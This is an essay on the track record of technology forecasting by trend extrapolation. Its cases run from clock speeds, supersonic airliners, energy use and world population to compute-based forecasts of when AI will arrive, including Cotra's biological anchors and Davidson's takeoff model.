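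Many expert forecasts were less accurate than trend extrapolation. Integrated assessment models, which combine the economy, energy and climate and inform the United Nations' climate reports, used to substantially overestimate the future cost of renewables. Baumgärtner and Farmer compared about 570 more recent scenarios with their own forecasts and found that 85% still had solar costs above their median forecast. But many of the scenarios started from outdated prices, and with that corrected, most roughly agreed with the trend. The modellers' recent pessimism thus came mainly from old data.

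In 2021, Meng and colleagues compared experts' direct estimates of energy technology costs with projections based on past costs and production, and found the projections more accurate, as *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* reports. Experts have sometimes been too optimistic about energy rather than too pessimistic. For several decades, forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three.

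Extrapolating how much solar power the world would use has worked less well. In 2015 Farmer and Lafond noted that if past growth continued, solar could provide 20% of the world's energy by 2027. In a favourable scenario from the International Energy Agency, solar panels would produce 16% of electricity in 2050. In 2024 they produced about 7% of the world's electricity, and electricity is about a fifth of the energy people use. The agency's scenario looks too cautious, but the extrapolation to 2027 is much further off. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that at current growth rates, solar and wind would supply all useful energy by around 2036, so their growth has to slow before then.

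Wind power shows how the decline in a total cost can slow even while one part keeps getting cheaper at the same rate. Turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year since 1980, but the other costs of building a wind farm have not fallen, perhaps because larger turbines are harder to install. As turbines get cheaper, these other costs make up more of the total. Baumgärtner and Farmer expect wind electricity to cost $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and eventually to level off at about $35, which extrapolating only the total cost would miss. Solar panels and their installation have both become about 12% cheaper each year, and Baumgärtner and Farmer forecast that solar electricity will cost $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050.

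### Trends compared with expert forecasts

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) examined past forecasts about many kinds of technology. It tested nine features of the forecasts, including the method, the subject and the place of publication, and only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods were best at predicting when something would happen, while experts were best at predicting whether it would happen at all. Simon's chess prediction fits this pattern because it came true, but thirty years late.

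The work began as a project for the US Department of Defense. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), analysts first checked 310 forecasts and later raised the total to 1,055. The extension started with 2,279 forecasts, of which they could check fewer than half.

In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) applied the same approach to forecasts made at least ten years ahead. A forecast counted as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast horizon before or after the predicted date, so a 20-year forecast could miss by up to six years.

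| Method | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 38 of 80 | 48% |
| Models | 41 of 109 | 38% |
| Scenarios | 40 of 133 | 30% |
| Experts | 10 of 61 | 16% |

The gap in accuracy between trend and expert forecasts is large, but 60 of the 61 expert forecasts come from one study, Gordon and Helmer's Delphi panels of 1964. The trend forecasts come from three documents, with success rates from 20% for food and agriculture to 68% for space technology. The questions also differed, because the United Nations projected the growth of cities, while Gordon and Helmer's panels mostly predicted when inventions would appear, often in vague terms. For example, they forecast that soldiers would have a light rocket weapon by 1984, which could describe the bazooka, introduced in 1942.

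*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser 2019) concludes that such studies are hard to learn from, including one Muehlhauser commissioned from Mullins. Few of them can separate the effect of the method from the difficulty of the question, and he finds their comparisons with random guessing unconvincing. The results in the table could mean that forecasts based on trends are about three times as reliable as those of experts, but they could also mean that trend forecasters chose easier questions.

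*What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) avoids part of this problem because all its forecasts come from one list. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener named 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by 2000. Richard Albright had eight experts rate each one on a five-point scale, and they judged about 45% to be accurate. The share was about 80% for computers and communication but under 50% in every other field. Hines, a futurist, later graded the list himself and judged 49% accurate.

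Albright attributes the difference to trends. By 1967 computing and communication equipment had been getting better and cheaper for years, so forecasters could see where it was heading. Human hibernation, among the lowest-rated forecasts, had no comparable record of steady progress. This explanation is plausible, but the list didn't consist of extrapolated curves, and some of the computing forecasts were easy to satisfy, such as "pervasive business use of computers", which was one of the highest-rated.

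Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser 2016) concludes from their wording that they expected 90% to 95% of the innovations to arrive in time. Karnofsky is more generous in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, arguing that getting 40% to 50% of interesting long-range predictions right is useful even if the forecasters were overconfident. An error formula like Farmer and Lafond's would have made Kahn and Wiener's confidence harder to justify.

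### The end of rising clock speeds

A processor's clock speed is the number of basic steps it takes per second, and one gigahertz (GHz) is a billion steps per second. The clock speed of Intel's fastest processors for personal computers rose from 0.025 GHz in 1989 to 1.5 GHz in late 2000, doubling about every two years. In December 2000, Intel announced that within five to ten years it would build processors with more than 400 million transistors, running at 10 GHz on less than one volt. The forecast speed was plausible because the existing trend would reach 10 GHz in 2006.

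Engineers also knew why clock speeds were rising. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM had explained how to make transistors smaller without making chips hotter, a rule now called Dennard scaling. The power that a transistor uses for switching is proportional to:

capacitance × voltage² × clock speed

Suppose designers divide every dimension of a transistor, and its voltage, by k. Its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt) falls by a factor of k, and it can switch k times as fast. Power per transistor is proportional to capacitance × voltage² × switching speed, so it changes by 1/k × 1/k² × k = 1/k². Since k² times as many transistors fit into the same area, the chip produces no more heat than before. With k at 1.4, each new generation had twice as many transistors and ran 40% faster at the same temperature.

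This worked only while the supply voltage kept falling. A transistor is a switch that leaks a little current when it is off. The leakage rises about tenfold for every 0.1 volts or so that designers lower the voltage at which the transistor turns on. By the early 2000s leakage was wasting a large share of some chips' power, and designers had to stop lowering the supply voltage at around one volt. At constant voltage, smaller and faster transistors each use as much power as the old ones did, so the heat from a given area doubles with every generation.

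Intel cancelled a planned 4 GHz Pentium 4 in October 2004 and stopped at 3.8 GHz the next month. Twenty years later, its fastest desktop processor peaked at 6.2 GHz.

Transistors kept shrinking, however, and Intel used the extra ones to put several processors, called cores, on each chip. In November 2006 it released a four-core product with 582 million transistors, running at 2.66 GHz. The 2000 announcement was therefore right about the number of transistors but wrong by almost a factor of four about clock speed. The first Pentium 4 had 42 million transistors, and NVIDIA's H100, an AI chip released in 2022, has 80 billion. The number therefore doubled every two years, as Moore predicted in 1975, although the H100 is also nearly four times as large. The number of transistors per unit of area doubled about every 2.4 years.

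Clock speed became a poor measure of progress in computing when it nearly stopped rising in 2005. Users wanted more computation, and several slower cores could provide it, as long as programmers could divide up the work. If a tenth of a program has to run in sequence, no number of cores can make it more than ten times faster. Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which is easy to divide, so training compute could keep growing.

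People who extrapolated more than one series could see the heat problem in advance. In early 2001 Pat Gelsinger, a senior Intel executive, warned that if chips kept developing as they had, the heat from each square centimetre would match a nuclear reactor's by 2005 and the sun's surface by 2015. Nobody could sell such a chip, so something in the trend had to change, but nobody could tell from the calculation whether overall progress in computing would slow down or continue by other means.

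Training compute could stop tracking AI progress, as clock speed stopped tracking computer performance, since GPT-5 improved on GPT-4.5 with less training compute. If growth in training compute slowed, forecasters would have to check whether developers were improving models in other ways before changing their predicted dates for AGI.

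## Which transport, energy and population trends ended around 1970, and why?

Several long-running trends ended or slowed around 1970, before the trend in clock speed did, and many of the people extending them were surprised. Simon and Minsky had no measurements of machine intelligence, but other forecasters of the 1960s had decades of data on aircraft speed, energy use and world population. They fitted curves to these data much as METR does to time horizons, so a lack of data can't explain every failed forecast of the period.

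### Record speeds and envelope curves

*Research and Development Contributions to Aviation Progress*, a joint study by the US Department of Defense, NASA and Department of Transportation, covers advances since 1925. It compares a biplane that cruised at about 75 mph with the Boeing 747, which cruised at 580 mph. If those speeds represent 1925 and 1970, cruising speed doubled about every 15 years. At that rate, it would have reached about 4,500 mph in 2015.

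Record speeds rose faster, doubling every 7.4 years between 1947, when the Bell X-1 broke the sound barrier in level flight at about 700 mph, and 1967, when the rocket-powered X-15 reached 4,520 mph. No single type of engine could have kept this up, since propellers lose efficiency near the speed of sound and jet engines overheat at several times that speed. Forecasters dealt with this by using envelope curves. The speeds reached with each type of engine follow a sigmoid, and the envelope runs along the tops of all the sigmoids, so a forecaster can extend it without knowing what the next engine will be.

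The physicist Robert Ayres defended this method. *Turning Point* (Ayres, 2006) restates his argument that the economy has a lot of inertia, so past trends are more likely to continue than not. But an envelope curve also assumes that a faster successor will always turn up and that somebody will pay for it. No crew has travelled appreciably faster than the Apollo crews who came back from the Moon in 1969 at nearly 25,000 mph. A line through the X-1 and the X-15 doesn't reach that speed until about 1985, so a forecaster who counted spacecraft could have concluded in 1969 that progress was speeding up. The X-15 still holds the speed record for a crewed, powered aeroplane.

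Cautious forecasts had a poor reputation at the time. In a report for the National Academy of Sciences, Clauser (1967, *Conservatives*) wrote that past predictions of aircraft speed had always turned out too low. Engineers saw the difficulties in front of them and imagined "a natural barrier ahead" at which the curve would flatten. Clauser was right about the record up to then, but the X-15 set its last speed record that same year. Seventeen years later, Murthy and Staib (1984) were still comparing eight models for forecasting the maximum speed of aeroplanes.

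### Supersonic airliners

Around 1960 Romberg, a Boeing engineer, expected supersonic transports to carry most long-haul traffic. A British government committee estimated in 1959 that airlines might buy between 150 and 500 of them. That year Robert Six, the president of Continental Airlines, told stockholders that a supersonic airliner would cost two and a half times as much as a subsonic jet but do more than three times the work, according to Invention & Technology's *Going Nowhere Fast*. On those figures, which leave out fuel, a supersonic fleet would need less capital for each passenger-mile.

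Fuel use was a major problem for supersonic airliners. Invention & Technology's *The Other SSTs* reports that Concorde, which Britain and France built together, burned three and a half times as much fuel per passenger-mile as a Boeing 747. A thin aircraft with narrow, swept-back wings suits supersonic flight but struggles to stay up at the speeds at which airliners take off and land. Designers had to compromise, which left little room for anything except fuel. Passengers and cargo made up about 6% of Concorde's weight, compared with 20% for a 747.

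President Kennedy announced an American competitor to Concorde in June 1963. Much of its support came from fear of Concorde. Horwitch writes that Najeeb Halaby, head of the aviation agency, warned Kennedy that a successful Concorde would eliminate more than 50,000 American jobs and that a president might one day have to fly in a foreign aircraft. HistoryLink reports that airlines ordered 122 of the American planes before anyone had built one.

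*The Supersonic Transport* (2019) traces the project through its reviews. Kennedy proposed a 350,000-pound aircraft that would fly at more than 2.2 times the speed of sound and cost about as much to run as a subsonic jet. Boeing won the contract with a design whose wings swung back in flight. The machinery that moved them was too heavy, and by the end of the decade the planned weight had reached 750,000 pounds. A heavier aircraft makes a louder sonic boom, the shock wave that people along the whole flight path hear as an explosion. Kennedy had limited the boom's pressure to 1.5 pounds per square foot while cruising, but the new design would produce 2.

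The government had already tested how people reacted to weaker sonic booms in 1964, when it exposed Oklahoma City to eight a day for five months, averaging 1.3 pounds per square foot. At the end, 73% of the residents polled thought they could learn to live with the booms, but more than 15,000 people complained and almost 5,000 claimed compensation for broken glass and plaster.

In March 1971 the House of Representatives voted 215 to 204 against further funding for the supersonic transport (SST), and the Senate followed by 51 to 46, as *Senate Defeats SST* reported the next day. In May the Senate rejected a plan to revive the project by 58 to 37, according to The Press' *S.S.T. Vote* (1971). The government had spent nearly a billion dollars on it. In 1972 the aviation agency banned commercial jets from making sonic booms over land.

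The first votes were close enough to have gone the other way, but Concorde is the best evidence that the trend would have ended anyway. Britain and France had signed a treaty with no exit clause, and they continued the project as its cost rose about fivefold. Only 14 aircraft entered service, less than a tenth of the committee's lowest estimate. Air France and British Airways took seven each, and six others never carried passengers. Restrictions on overland flight also reduced Concorde's market, so politics played a part, but even without them an airline that had to pay for the fuel and the development would have had little reason to buy one.

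By about 1980, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment no longer expected ordinary airliners to get faster. Its report *Advanced High-Speed Aircraft* described the next long-range subsonic jets as cruising at up to 600 mph. Airliners still fly at about that speed, but they have become cheaper to run, quieter and safer, which a graph of speed doesn't show.

### Electricity, oil and a thousand reactors

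American electricity use grew by about 7% a year for decades until 1973, doubling roughly every ten years. At that rate, it would have multiplied by 6.2 between 1973 and 2000, but it roughly doubled.

Craig, Gadgil and Koomey (2002), in *What Can History Teach Us?*, compared long-range forecasts of American energy use with actual use in 2000. The last official forecast before the 1973 oil embargo extended the growth rate of the previous two decades, about 3.6% a year, to predict 201 exajoules. Actual use was 103. After the embargo, one of the original forecasters accounted for higher prices and new policies and still predicted 172. Nearly all the 1970s forecasts in the comparison were too high.

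Several of these forecasts relied on relationships that had held closely for decades. In the 1960s Chauncey Starr, an engineer, plotted energy use against national output and found an almost straight line. He assumed that the line would continue and that output would keep growing as before, but neither happened. Another of his graphs showed the share of the country's energy that went into generating electricity, which had been rising by 2.6% a year. On that trend it would have reached 50% in 2000, but the actual figure was 33%. The same line reaches 100% in 2027, so the trend had to bend by then, but in his article Starr didn't discuss when it would.

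These trends supported even larger forecasts for nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Commission expected about 1,000 reactors in the United States by 2000, but about 100 were running that year. If the commission assumed that demand would keep growing at 7%, the slowdown in demand explains roughly a threefold error, and the other factor of three comes from nuclear power's share of the market. Craig and colleagues write that the commission designed a 1962 forecast to show a need for nuclear plants, and that the growth in nuclear power's share was based on judgement. The forecast combined a measured trend with a guess, and the guess was about as wrong as the extrapolation. The cost of nuclear plants did not fall as the commission had predicted, and by the 1980s utilities had stopped ordering them.

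Other graphs were based on even less evidence. A month after the embargo, President Nixon published a curve that showed American oil imports falling to zero by 1980, but imports were higher that year than in 1973. Craig and colleagues call the curve a sketch in support of a policy.

The trend broke at the time of the embargo, but higher oil prices don't fully explain the break. In 1979 the economists Hudson and Jorgenson forecast energy use in 2000 using oil and electricity prices that turned out to be almost exactly right. Their forecast of 168 exajoules was still more than 60% too high. Models of this kind give the right answer for 2000 only if energy prices are set at several times their actual level, because they miss the gains in efficiency. After the shocks of 1973 and 1979, manufacturers and governments improved cars, refrigerators and buildings, and the economy kept growing with much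 less energy than the earlier relationship between energy use and growth implied.

A forecast can also be accurate because its errors cancel out. A 1963 study by the research institute Resources for the Future correctly predicted energy use in 1980, but growth had been faster than predicted until 1970 and slower afterwards. The method would have seemed sound in 1980, yet the study's middle projection for 2000 was 37% too high. Its lead author later wrote that a forecaster is "a captive of the time of writing".

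### The Henry Adams curve

J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist, gives a different account of the same break in his book *Where Is My Flying Car?* In 1907 the historian Henry Adams observed that the power the world got from coal was growing exponentially. Hall extends this to a trend of about 7% a year in usable energy over 300 years, with 3% from population growth, 2% from efficiency and 2% from energy use per person. On his graph, American energy use per person follows a smooth curve, which he calls the Henry Adams curve, until the 1970s and then falls below it. Hall blames this drop for a slowdown in technology and wants the country to return to the curve.

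The curve fits less well than it appears to. *The Gee-Whiz Energy Graph* (2022) points out that the graph starts at 2 kilowatts instead of zero, which makes the rise look more than twice as steep, and that Hall's line adds a constant 2.5 kilowatts to an exponential growing 2% a year. With every source of energy included, use per person stayed near 4 kilowatts through the 1800s, rose unevenly from 1897, peaked at 12 kilowatts in 1979 and has since declined to about 10. Between 1897 and 1973 it grew by an average of 1.4% a year, a 2.9-fold increase, whereas 2% a year would have produced a 4.5-fold increase.

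Hall replies that firewood, the country's largest source of energy until the 1880s, shouldn't count because people burned it for heat and got almost no useful work from it. That is a fair reason to plot a different series, but a graph of energy use that leaves out wood shows growth when a household switches its stove from wood to coal, even if nothing else changes. The supposed 300-year trend in energy per person was mostly a rise over about 80 years.

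Both sides agree that something changed in the 1970s but disagree about the cause. *The Anti-Promethean Backlash* (2022), an essay for the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, reproduces Hall's chart and groups the break with the end of the Moon landings, supersonic travel and new nuclear plants. It attributes all of these to a change in values, in which people who had become materially secure cared less about material gain and more about their surroundings. *Elois Ate Your Flying Car*, a review of Hall's book, also endorses his thesis. Critics answer that oil prices roughly quadrupled in 1973 and 1974, which would have reduced energy use regardless of people's values.

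Hudson and Jorgenson's forecast showed that price alone can't explain the change in energy use. Changed values don't explain why each dollar of output needed less energy, unless they worked through efficiency standards, and engineers had found large savings that paid for themselves. Hall's case is stronger for nuclear power, where regulation did add to costs, than for energy use as a whole, where using less energy for the same result isn't a loss of technology.

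### Infinity on Friday the 13th

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published a formula for the world's population in *Science*. The formula gives an infinite population on Friday, 13 November 2026.

Biologists usually assumed that a population grows more slowly as it gets more crowded, which produces a sigmoid. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people differ from fruit flies in a milk bottle because they communicate. A larger population can cooperate against its environment, so growth might speed up as numbers rise. They wrote this as:

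dN/dt = a × N^(1 + 1/k)

Here N is the number of people, dN/dt is the number added each year, and a and k are constants. If k is 1, the right-hand side is a × N², and a population twice as large adds four times as many people a year. The solution is:

N = K/(t₀ − t)^k

Here t is the date, K is another constant, and t₀ is the date at which the denominator reaches zero and N becomes infinite. This is superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes about half the time left before t₀.

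They fitted the formula to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and got K = 1.79 × 10^11, k = 0.99 and t₀ = 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years. The estimates typically deviated from the formula by about 7%, a remarkably close fit for three constants over almost two thousand years. They also calculated that, with the formula and the population figures available in their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

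The forecast did well for decades after publication. Umpleby lists a 1987 article titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that the population was ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to the final date. *End of the world in 2026?* says the population and the formula diverged around 2000.

| Year | Population on the formula | Actual population | Growth rate on the formula | Actual growth rate |
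|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 3.3 billion | 3.7 billion | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| 1987 | 4.7 billion | 5.1 billion | 2.5% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.9 billion | 14% | 1% |

The break appears much earlier in the growth rate, which peaked in the late 1960s and then fell, while the formula required it to keep rising. By 1987 growth was well below what the formula required, but the population was still above the formula's prediction because it had started from a higher level. The forecast therefore looked successful to people who checked only the total for about 20 years after the growth rate began to fall. On 13 November 2026 the world had about 8.3 billion people.

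The published margin of 5.5 years didn't cover this possibility, because it assumed that the formula was correct. Even under that assumption, the margin may have been too narrow. *End of the world in 2026?* reports that a version with k = 1.17, which reaches infinity around 2100, also fits reasonably well. Yakovenko refitted the data in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions* and found that growth had followed this kind of curve only since about 1700, with the curve reaching infinity in 2030. Growth had therefore followed the curve for more than 250 years before departing from it within a decade.

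Von Foerster and his colleagues didn't believe the population would become infinite, and the Friday date was largely a joke, but *Time* presented him as the latest person "to cry extinction of the human race". Their paper was a warning about what would happen without population control, and they recommended reducing family size to just over two children. When critics wrote to *Science*, they replied in 1962 with an article on the difference between projections and forecasts. The distinction is fair, but it makes the formula hard to fault, because any departure from it can be credited to the warning. Craig and colleagues make the same point about energy forecasts that lead people to change course.

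Population growth slowed because families had fewer children. Hudson Institute, the research group that Herman Kahn founded, expected growth to slow mainly because of urbanisation and affluence. The 1960 model assumed that more people and better technology would always lead to more births, but richer people chose smaller families. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, treats the formula as a model of technology as much as of population, in which more people produce more ideas, and those ideas support more people. On this reading, the slowdown in births in the 1960s broke this feedback loop, and Alexander suggests that AI could restore it by turning money into researchers. Some forecasters now fit the same kind of superexponential curve to AI data.

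### What stopped each trend

Four kinds of cause recur in these cases, usually in combination:

| Trend | Physical limits | Cost | Politics | Satiated demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner speed | High drag and little room for payload | Fuel and development | Ban on sonic booms over land | Few travellers would pay for the hours saved |
| US energy use | None close | Oil shocks of 1973 and 1979 | Efficiency standards | Most homes in hot areas had air conditioning |
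| Nuclear reactors | None close | Plants did not get cheaper | Regulation and public opposition | Electricity use grew more slowly |
| World population | None reached | Raising children in cities | Family planning programmes | Parents wanted fewer children |

All of these trends could physically have gone further when they ended. Concorde, for example, flew at twice the speed of sound for 27 years. Physical limits mattered because they made each further step more expensive, as leakage and heat later did for clock speed. The end of a trend is harder to calculate than a physical limit because it depends on what people will pay. It is even harder to see on a graph when customers have as much as they want, because the technology can keep improving after that.

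### Who could see it coming

The US government could see the problems with supersonic airliners from the start. The Stanford Research Institute, which supplied the market estimates for Kennedy's proposal, had concluded that there was "no economic justification" for the programme. Kennedy told Congress that it might fail because of technical problems, poor economics or sonic booms, and all three problems occurred. In 1969 Nixon commissioned two reviews, one of which recommended ending the project. He went ahead anyway, and the executive branch tried to keep the unfavourable reports confidential. *The Supersonic Transport* gives much of the credit for public opposition to William Shurcliff, who ran a campaign against the sonic boom from home in the evenings. A forecaster outside government who had only the trend in aircraft speeds and the number of airline orders would have missed most of this.

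American oil output peaked in 1970 and imports rose rapidly. These warning signs were public, yet Resources' *Energy the Loss of Innocence* recalls that nobody thought the problem likely to threaten the country's place in the world. Planners at the oil company Shell, however, had written scenarios before 1973 in which a few producing countries used their growing market power. They did not predict the date of that year's oil embargo, but their scenarios helped Shell adjust faster when it came.

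Forecasters who examined how energy was used did better than those who extrapolated total consumption. By the late 1970s almost every household in California's Sacramento valley had an air conditioner. The state's energy commission reasoned that households would not buy many more, and correctly forecast slower growth in electricity use. This forecast also relied on judgement, because demand could still have risen if people had built larger houses or kept them colder, but the judgement was about something specific that could be counted.

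Starr's trend for electricity's share and the formula for world population both had obvious limits, but those limits gave only the latest possible dates for the trends to end. Electricity's share fell below its trend long before 2027, and population growth slowed more than half a century before the date when the formula would have given an infinite population.

Warnings were also often wrong. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that England would run short of coal and decline. He had good geological data but did not foresee oil. *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 computer study, predicted collapse partly because its model had a fixed stock of resources. The collapse disappeared when critics added substitution and new technology to the model.

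Experts had trouble telling the good warnings from the bad ones. In the 1970s the physicist Amory Lovins published a low-energy scenario that came very close to actual American energy use in 2000, although he had expected use to be falling by then and renewable sources to supply far more of it. In a survey that Craig and colleagues describe, close to 200 energy experts graded the period's studies from A to E. Those who favoured growth and nuclear power gave Lovins's work an E for analytical quality, while those who favoured conservation gave it an A minus.

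## How did forecasts anchored on the brain's computing power turn out?

Computing power has one of the longest records of exponential growth of any technology. From the 1980s onwards, some forecasters used this trend to predict when human-level AI would arrive. They estimated how many operations a human brain performs, projected the price of computing, and worked out the year in which a machine with the same computing power would be affordable.

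### Moravec and Kurzweil

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power from the retina's. He based his rough figure for the retina on the number of operations computer vision programs needed to do similar work. He then scaled it up to the whole brain and got 10^13 operations a second, a speed he expected supercomputers to reach by 2010.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil used the same method in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) but estimated the brain's computing power at 10^16 operations a second, which he expected $1,000 to buy by around 2020. He predicted human-level AI for 2029, which left several years to develop the software. The two estimates of the brain's computing power differ by a factor of a thousand, which shifts the date when matching hardware reaches a given price by 15 years if computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months.

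Moravec's hardware forecast was too cautious, since Japan's Earth Simulator passed 3 × 10^13 operations a second in 2002. But nobody knew in 2002 or 2010 how to make such a machine do what a brain does. In a 2022 post on the method, Alexander reports one explanation from Yudkowsky, that Moravec counted the computation a brain uses while running but ignored the computation it takes to train one.

### Cotra's six anchors

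Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, made training the centre of the forecast. Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, wanted to know when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, one that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She first estimated how much compute this would take with the methods of 2020. Because there is no single way to count the compute that went into a human brain, she used six, called biological anchors, and gave each a probability:

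| Anchor | Basis | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Feedback within seconds or minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback after about a year | 10^38 | 15% |
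| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor predicts | – | 10% |

The highest median is ten trillion times the lowest. For the lifetime anchor, Cotra multiplied 10^15 FLOP a second, her central estimate of the brain's computing power, by the billion seconds in 32 years. The result, 10^24 FLOP, was only about ten times what the StarCraft program AlphaStar had used in 2019. She raised it a thousandfold, partly because AI models learn from far more data than children do. She then ruled out amounts of compute that companies had already used and gave less weight to amounts they could easily afford, reasoning that somebody would probably have built such a model already. That brought the median to 10^28 FLOP.

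For the evolution anchor, she assumed that the average ancestor had the nervous system of a tiny worm. Over 10^16 seconds, with 10^21 animals alive at a time and 10^4 FLOP a second each, the total is 10^41 FLOP.

The other four anchors use a formula:

training FLOP = F × H × 1,700 × P^0.8

- F is the number of operations the model performs in a subjective second, the time it takes to process as much as a person does in one second. Cotra set it at 10^16, ten times her figure for the brain.
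- P is the number of parameters. Existing networks suggested about 3 × 10^14 for a model of this size, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.
- H is the effective horizon, roughly how many subjective seconds a model has to work before a developer can tell whether a change has improved it.
- The rest of the formula, 1,700 × P^0.8, estimates how many such stretches of experience the model needs.

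The horizon is short for predicting the next word and could be minutes for handling a customer's phone call. Cotra thought it might be months or years for learning new skills as efficiently as people do, because natural selection had judged that ability over whole generations. She called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. For the medium-horizon anchor, its median is about nine hours, or 32,000 seconds:

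10^16 × 32,000 × 1,700 × (3 × 10^14)^0.8 ≈ 2 × 10^35

Cotra combined probability distributions instead of single values, which gave her a lower median of 3 × 10^34.

### From FLOP to a year

To turn an amount of compute into a date, Cotra projected three trends from 2025. A dollar would buy 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2025, and the price of compute would halve every two and a half years. The cost of the most expensive training run would start at $1 billion and double every two years until it reached 1% of the output of the largest economy, which would grow by 3% a year. Better algorithms would also reduce the compute required, which for the medium-horizon anchor would halve every two years but fall by no more than a factor of 1,000 over the century.

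A simplified version of the medium-horizon forecast, with single values and an economy of $21 trillion in 2020, runs as follows:

| Year | FLOP per dollar | Largest budget | Affordable FLOP | Required FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4 × 10^17 | $1 billion | 4 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^33 |
| 2030 | 1.6 × 10^18 | $6 billion | 9 × 10^27 | 9 × 10^32 |
| 2035 | 6.4 × 10^18 | $32 billion | 2 × 10^29 | 1.7 × 10^32 |
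| 2040 | 2.6 × 10^19 | $181 billion | 4.6 × 10^30 | 3 × 10^31 |
| 2044 | 7.8 × 10^19 | $427 billion | 3.3 × 10^31 | 3 × 10^31 |

The affordable amount overtakes the required amount late in 2043. Cotra made this comparison for all six anchors, using their full distributions, and took the weighted average of the results. According to Epoch AI's summary, the model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050. In her announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that the numbers were "very much in flux".

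### Measured and judged inputs

Cotra had data on the price of compute, the cost of training runs and the efficiency of image-recognition algorithms. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares her figures for these three inputs with answers from superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, in a tournament on existential risk. The tournament had no question on how much compute a transformative model would have needed in 2020.

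That quantity depends mostly on judgement. The number of synapses and the size of the genome are measurements, but they don't establish how large a model has to be, how long its horizon is or which anchor deserves the most weight. The limits on spending and on algorithmic progress were also judgements. Changing one judged input by a factor of ten in the simplified forecast gives these dates:

| Change | Effect on required FLOP | Date |
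|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2043 |
| Horizon ten times shorter | 10 times less | 2039 |
| Horizon ten times longer | 10 times more | 2051 |
| Model ten times smaller | 63 times less | 2037 |
| Model ten times larger | 63 times more | 2057 |

Model size matters more than the horizon because it enters the formula twice. A larger model uses more compute per second of experience and also needs more experience. Increases delay the date more than decreases bring it forward, because in the 2040s spending reaches its limit and algorithms stop improving, leaving mainly cheaper hardware to provide the remaining compute.

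A factor of ten is small compared with the uncertainty in these inputs. The three neural-network anchors differ only in their horizons, and their medians range from 10^31 to 10^38. Cotra's model gave an 18% chance of transformative AI by 2036 with her best-guess inputs, 2% with conservative inputs, and 45% with aggressive ones.

### Davidson's feedback loop

Cotra treated algorithmic progress as a trend that continues at the same pace whatever AI can do. Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, dropped this assumption in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023). In Davidson's model, AI systems automate a growing share of work, including research on chips and algorithms, before AGI arrives. This automation speeds up the research, which produces better AI that can automate more of the work.

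The model also needs a judgment of the gap in effective compute between AI that can readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2022, and AI that can do all of them. Davidson's best guess was a factor of 10,000. If effective compute grew 3.6-fold a year, closing that gap would take about seven years, but with the feedback loop Davidson expected it to take about three. He took the compute requirement for AGI mostly from Cotra, so the uncertainty in her anchors also applies to his model. The model moved the median date for AGI from the early 2050s to the early 2040s.

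### The unknown algorithm

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Yudkowsky rejected forecasts anchored on the brain's computing power. He argued that an AI that works differently from a brain might need far more or far fewer operations, and that its compute needs couldn't be predicted because nobody knew what algorithm the first human-level AI would use. He compared the method to forecasting AGI for the year when computers can draw 20 watts because a brain runs on 20 watts.

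Yudkowsky also expected researchers to find a better approach long before the 2050s. He thought new methods would make AI training less like evolution, which found the brain by blind search, and more like a child, who learns a great deal from little experience. *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* argues that if the brain's learning algorithm is fundamentally different from a neural network's, there is no reason to expect the two to follow the same scaling laws.

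In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky accepts most of the criticisms he had heard but argues that the anchors can still limit how late AGI is likely to be. If a huge training run with known methods would work, an algorithm that needs less compute could only bring the date forward. This answers Yudkowsky's objection when the anchors are used to argue against late dates, but it gives no reason to doubt early ones. The argument also assumes that the huge run would work, and Cotra gave a 10% chance that even the evolution anchor was too low.

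Alexander considers another reply, that a new algorithm only does more efficiently what unlimited compute could already do. It would therefore count as algorithmic progress, which Cotra had included. But she had assumed steady progress with a ceiling, and a sudden thousandfold gain would not fit that assumption.

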